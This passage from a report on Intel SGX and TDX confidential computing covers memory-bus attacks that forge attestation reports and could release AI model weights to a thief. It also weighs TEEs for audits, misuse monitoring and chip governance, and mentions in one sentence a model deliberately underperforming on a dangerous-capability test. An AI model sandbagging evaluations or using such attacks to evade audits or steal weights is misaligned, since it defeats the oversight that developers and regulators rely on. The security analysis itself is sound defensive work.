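One weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. Its output depends only on the key, the address and the data. *SecDDR* (2022) explains that a block therefore produces the same ciphertext whenever it holds the same value. Someone who watches the memory traffic can compile a dictionary of ciphertexts for known values and recognise those values when they recur. The original SGX avoided this by mixing a counter into the encryption. Dropping the counters also caused the other weakness, the lack of freshness protection, which lets an attacker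 put old data back.

WireTap exploited deterministic encryption to extract an SGX attestation key, using an interposer that cost about $1,000 and only observed memory traffic. Battering RAM used an interposer that cost under $50 and altered the traffic. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, this interposer made two memory addresses point to the same location, which let an attacker replay or move ciphertext and eventually read and write enclave memory in plaintext. Both attacks applied to third-generation Xeons with DDR4 memory. TDX runs on later processors with DDR5, so neither attack affected it, but that protection lasted less than a month.

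*TEE.fail* extended the listening attack to DDR5 at the end of October 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They targeted the key that certifies attestation keys. An Intel enclave holds this key, and both SGX and TDX depend on it. They recovered it by watching the enclave produce a single signature on a fully patched machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on any computer.

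Chuang and colleagues also showed how an attacker could deceive customers of confidential GPUs, who check separate reports for the trust domain and the GPU. Nothing tied the two reports to the same machine, so the researchers forged the TDX report and borrowed a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, without having to break the GPU's own protection. The programs they ran this way, with no TEE, included the user interface of a language model.

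*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of freshness protection. Its interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, makes the memory silently discard a write, so the processor later reads the old contents as if they were new. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to keep up, but DDRop runs at full speed, so it is harder to notice. The researchers used it to stop the TDX Module from clearing the tables that control where a trust domain's memory is located. This left old data of their choosing in the tables, which let a trust domain they controlled reach any physical address in the machine.

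What an attacker gains depends on the integrity mode:

- **Logical integrity**, the default, allowed the researchers to damage other customers' trust domains. They switched a victim into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original data, so that its attestation status did not change.
- **Cryptographic integrity** blocks this attack on a victim, because the victim's memory uses a different key and the tampering would show.
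- **Either mode** allowed them to forge a measurement. They started a trust domain of their own with whatever software they liked and replaced its recorded measurement with that of an approved program. The TDX Module then issued a valid report for it.

Requiring cryptographic integrity therefore protects the contents of a customer's running trust domain from DDRop, but it does not protect the customer from an impostor that requests the same secrets.

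This is unlikely to change on existing servers. Intel told the TEE.fail team that it could not change the memory encryption of current processors with an update. TCB recovery does not help, because there is no patched version to move to.

### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, so they do not accept these results as failures of their products. Intel wrote in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

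De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is supposed to protect data "even from the cloud provider", which has physical access to the servers. The attacker needs one short visit to install the interposer, then works entirely through software. A technician or contractor could make the visit, a supplier could fit the device before delivery, or a government could compel access.

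The vendors are right about their documentation, since Intel's white paper on TDX explicitly disclaims replay through physical attacks. But the researchers have the better argument about what customers think they are buying. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes the usual description of a TEE, which is that it "can keep the cloud provider from seeing what is being computed". Given the vendors' exclusion, that protection covers the cloud provider's software and the staff who work through it, but not anyone with physical access to the server. Chuang and colleagues advise, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

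### Attested connections that lead elsewhere

An attacker may also be able to send the customer to the wrong machine. Attested TLS combines remote attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, so that a client can check a TEE while connecting to it. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert such a connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing, SC Media reported in July 2026. They tried seven methods of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

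SC Media names two affected systems, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. It reports no test specific to TDX, but the weakness is in the protocol rather than in one maker's chip, so companies that use attested TLS with TDX should not assume they are safe. The key-release procedure described earlier stops an attacker who can only forward messages, but not one who has compromised the machine that holds the private key. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, is adding formal verification (a mathematical check of the protocol's logic) to its work on a standard.

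### From a forged report to stolen weights

For an AI company, the forged reports are the most dangerous of these results. Suppose an attacker has used a TEE.fail interposer on one Xeon server. The attacker obtains the company's encrypted weights, which the cloud operator stores anyway, and generates a key pair on an ordinary computer. They then write a report containing the public key and the measurement of the company's approved program, which is not secret, and sign it.

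The company's key server runs its checks. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to Intel, the firmware is current, debugging is off and the measurement matches, so the server encrypts the model key with the attacker's public key and sends it. The attacker then decrypts the weights on a machine that has no TEE. Guards and cameras around the server that runs the model don't help, because nobody has touched that server. Running the key server on the company's own premises, one of the options in the design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, doesn't prevent the attack either, because the key server is working as intended.

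The company can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from a list of processors it knows are in secure buildings. A key stolen from a second-hand server would then be useless against the company. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, or proof that a machine is in a trusted cloud, and say that several blockchain projects are introducing them.

A list of approved processors does not stop an insider at an approved data centre. With DDRop, the insider could start a rogue trust domain on a listed processor and obtain a report with a forged measurement and a genuine signature. The company would have to detect the DDRop interposer or rely on the data centre to keep it out.

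## What SGX and TDX can contribute to weight security and compute governance

Compute governance means using control over AI chips to set rules for AI development or check compliance with them. For example, a government might limit who can buy the chips or require their owners to report large training runs. Many proposals for compute governance and for keeping model weights secret rely on secure hardware. How much SGX or TDX can contribute depends on the adversary. A thief working over a network has no physical access to the server, but a developer who wants to fool an auditor may own it, and a chip owner who rejects a rule can keep the machine for years and take it apart.

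Much of the writing on this subject consists of arguments about systems nobody has built yet, and only some of it mentions SGX or TDX by name.

### Why Intel usually supplies only the host

Most AI computation runs on GPUs, so Intel's part in these schemes is usually the host processor. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a processor TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, such as TDX or AMD's SEV. SGX does not meet this requirement, so it matters for large models mainly because it still signs TDX's reports.

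Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not support a confidential mode as of October 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. In November 2025, Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each with different hardware. A developer in that position can't protect every copy of its weights with TDX, and a thief could target the least protected copy.

Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format, published through the IETF, for attesting a TDX virtual machine together with its GPUs on Azure. The TEE.fail researchers had paired a forged TDX report with a genuine GPU report from another computer. A combined format would help against this attack only if it ties both reports to one machine.

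### Keeping weights from thieves and insiders

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the US research organisation RAND, is the standard reference on weight theft. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
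|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff use weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on data leaving |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A completely isolated network |

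Confidential computing first appears at SL4, with the qualification "when available". The experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, although RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. RAND also attached three conditions, which apply to any TEE:

- The TEE must protect against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
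- The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

A careful developer can meet the condition on code with TDX, because attestation identifies the code. The common arrangement, in which the developer creates the key and sends it to the trust domain, fails the condition on keys, but a design that manages keys inside the TEE could meet it. TDX fails the condition on physical attacks, as TEE.fail and DDRop demonstrated. It is better suited to defending against the criminals and rogue administrators of SL3 than against the state agencies of SL4, which can pay or pressure a technician to open a server.

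RAND doesn't expect any one measure to stop a state. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. One candidate is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the place where the weights are kept. RAND suggests a limit of about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or 1.6 kilobytes per second, so a full copy would take 20 years to leak. The limit also applies to encrypted data, so an attacker who obtains the decryption key with a forged attestation report still needs the encrypted weights, which the limit keeps inside. However, RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide this kind of isolation. A company that just rents a TDX machine would therefore have little besides TDX to stop a thief.

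Current thinking on SL5 is moving away from relying on the host processor. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They criticise NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs for relying on a processor TEE to isolate memory and verify code. They call for AI chips that control access to their own memory, hold their own keys and decrypt data only internally, so that an attacker who compromises the host learns nothing. TDX would then no longer guard the weights. But they warn that chipmakers need years to develop such features, so for now a developer that wants confidential GPUs must also rely on a processor TEE.

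The protections AI companies have announced so far rely more on other measures. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, including two-person approval for access to weights and an early form of the limit on outgoing data. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built prototypes of highly secured, isolated working environments and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. It also added goals for the physical security of its data centres. The public roadmap doesn't mention TEEs, but Anthropic redacts details that could help attackers, so the omission is weak evidence about whether it uses them.

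Security companies are also trying to standardise the release of weights to approved machines. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, from September 2026, is an open standard for this, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Even isolating the weights perfectly would leave some of a developer's secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable training technique can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

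### Proving a test result without handing over the model

A developer may want to prove to a regulator that its model passed a safety test without revealing the weights, and the auditor may want to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) addressed this sort of problem, urging developers to make claims that outsiders can verify. One of its recommendations was to develop secure hardware for machine learning, including enclaves on ordinary processors.

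Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of such a system. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. Through attestation, the developer and the auditor check that a TEE is running publicly available software that they trust. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
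3. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
4. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE confirms that it has loaded a model with the same hash. It returns the answer with a statement that connects it to the test score.

The prototype ran a small Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues name TDX as compatible but did not test it. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for an unprotected GPU, mainly because it ran on a processor without a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its processor run without an enclave, which cost $2.61. The team expects a version with confidential GPUs to have an overhead as low as five times. The GPU benchmarks described earlier suggest it could be much lower.

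Physical access is a more serious problem. The paper assumes that memory encryption defeats physical attackers, but TEE.fail disproved this for TDX a few months later. A developer that extracted an attestation key from one of its own servers could publish a perfect score for a model that was never tested. An auditor that hosted the machine instead could use a similar attack to steal the weights. The two sides could put the machine in a building that neither controls, but they would then have to trust whoever runs the building.

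### What a measurement can and cannot prove

For an attestation to identify the model as well as the code, the measured program has to hash the weights and include the hash in the attestation. An auditor can then conclude that these exact weights received this score on this test. If the developer fine-tunes the model even slightly, the old score no longer applies to it.

Schnabl and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. Memory limits forced them to compress the model, and the compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Some of that gap came from other settings. Their system can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, but not that the two behave alike.

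The hash also doesn't show how the model will behave outside the test. If a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities, the TEE will certify the low score. A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights by giving it new instructions or tools. An attestation from one machine doesn't show whether the developer is running an untested model on another.

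Two incidents in November 2026 show how a service can fail even if its hardware works as designed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), an article on whether TEEs such as TDX help, describes both. At Phala, whose staff produced the B300 benchmark discussed earlier, the breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited two flaws in the company's software to run malicious code inside the TEE. The attestation correctly identified the flawed software.

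Publishing the software lets outsiders look for such flaws, but they may not find them in time. The company teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. It noticed in August that some administrative functions had no password, but it missed the two steps the attacker combined. Miller adds that four volunteer reviews, including his own, overlooked a flaw in the encryption of another service, Venice.

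A TEE is only one way to check which model produced an answer. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company first called the project "provable inference" but renamed it "inference verification" because it believes there are several ways to reach the necessary level of assurance.

### Private prompts and misuse monitoring

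AI companies recently began selling confidential computing as a way to hide customers' prompts from the companies themselves. Cohere added it to its Model Vault service in September 2026 and plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). OpenAI began testing a similar feature, Private Inference, with a small group of customers on 25 November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The Confidential Computing Consortium wants the US government to define assurance levels for such services, so that providers can credibly show that they can't access user data.

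A provider that can't read its customers' prompts also can't read those of a customer planning a cyberattack. Automated filters can still check each request, but some misuse can be seen only across many requests. According to Anthropic's roadmap, stopping coordinated espionage can require investigators to look for patterns across many users.

OpenAI's answer, Private Safety Processing, automatically links related interactions and reports only a narrow signal about the type of activity, without showing staff the prompts. In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) (OpenAI Adds an AI Safety Layer That Detects Misuse Without Retaining Enterprise Data), the Chinese trade site CBINEWS quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers the design feasible but hard to verify. He contrasts it with Anthropic's approach of keeping enough content to investigate a case. OpenAI's system leaves the evidence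 with the customer and gives OpenAI only an alert.

That division works when the customer is an honest company with one rogue employee. If the customer is the attacker, OpenAI gets an alert but can't easily tell whether it is a false alarm.

TDX could make part of this arrangement verifiable. A misuse detector could run in the same trust domain as the model, and the measurement would then cover both. Customers would want to inspect the detector to check that it doesn't leak their prompts, but publishing it would help attackers evade it. The provider could keep the detector secret and publish only the code that restricts what an alert can contain. Customers could then confirm that little information gets out, though they still wouldn't know what triggers an alert.

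### Enforcing rules on an unwilling owner

Governments already use export controls to keep advanced AI chips from some buyers. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that these controls are inadequate on their own. To be effective, they must be broad, which harms American chip firms and encourages other countries to build supply chains that exclude those firms. The report proposes "on-chip governance", in which security features on AI chips help manage the risks while protecting users' privacy. It recommends government incentives for chipmakers to improve those features.

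A year earlier, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had laid out a system for verifying that large training runs follow rules. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records that let it prove to inspectors which training run had produced the snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large run. Shavit excludes consumer devices and aims to keep models and training data confidential.

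Later proposals add more functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses limits on how many AI chips an owner can connect together, and chips that report their location, which could let an honest buyer prove that the chips haven't gone to a banned customer. In a November 2023 demonstration, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a Wired article that CNAS (2024) excerpted.

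TDX is poorly suited to enforcing rules on a chip's owner. The owner can shut down a monitoring program or move the GPUs to a server without TDX, where they work normally. A rule that the owner can't avoid has to be built into the AI chip, which is where most of these proposals put it.

Physical access remains a problem even if enforcement moves to the AI chip, because the owner has unlimited time to extract the chip's attestation key. A list of processors in trusted buildings doesn't help when the untrusted party owns the site.

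Researchers and engineers have several answers, each with limits:

- **Tamper-evident casing** shows that someone has opened a machine. It works only if an inspector visits, and by then the owner may have finished a forbidden training run.
- **Inspections** can find interposers and broken seals. They require the owner or its government to let inspectors in, and they don't cover chips that nobody has declared.
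- **Dedicated security circuits** can make physical attacks much harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) accepts that an off-switch in firmware could fall to an attack on a single weak point. It therefore proposes thousands of security blocks in each chip, each of which checks separately for permission to operate. This would apply only to future chips, and the millions already sold would remain outside the system.

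These measures work best when they are used together and the owner has agreed to the rules but might cheat. An owner who refuses inspections can eventually defeat the casing, and perhaps the circuits too.

Such features also create political problems. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room foreign competitors will have. Any treaty that relied on TDX reports would face a similar objection, because Intel, an American company, issues the certificates behind them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But they concede that a flaw in any of those TEEs could then leak the model and the test.
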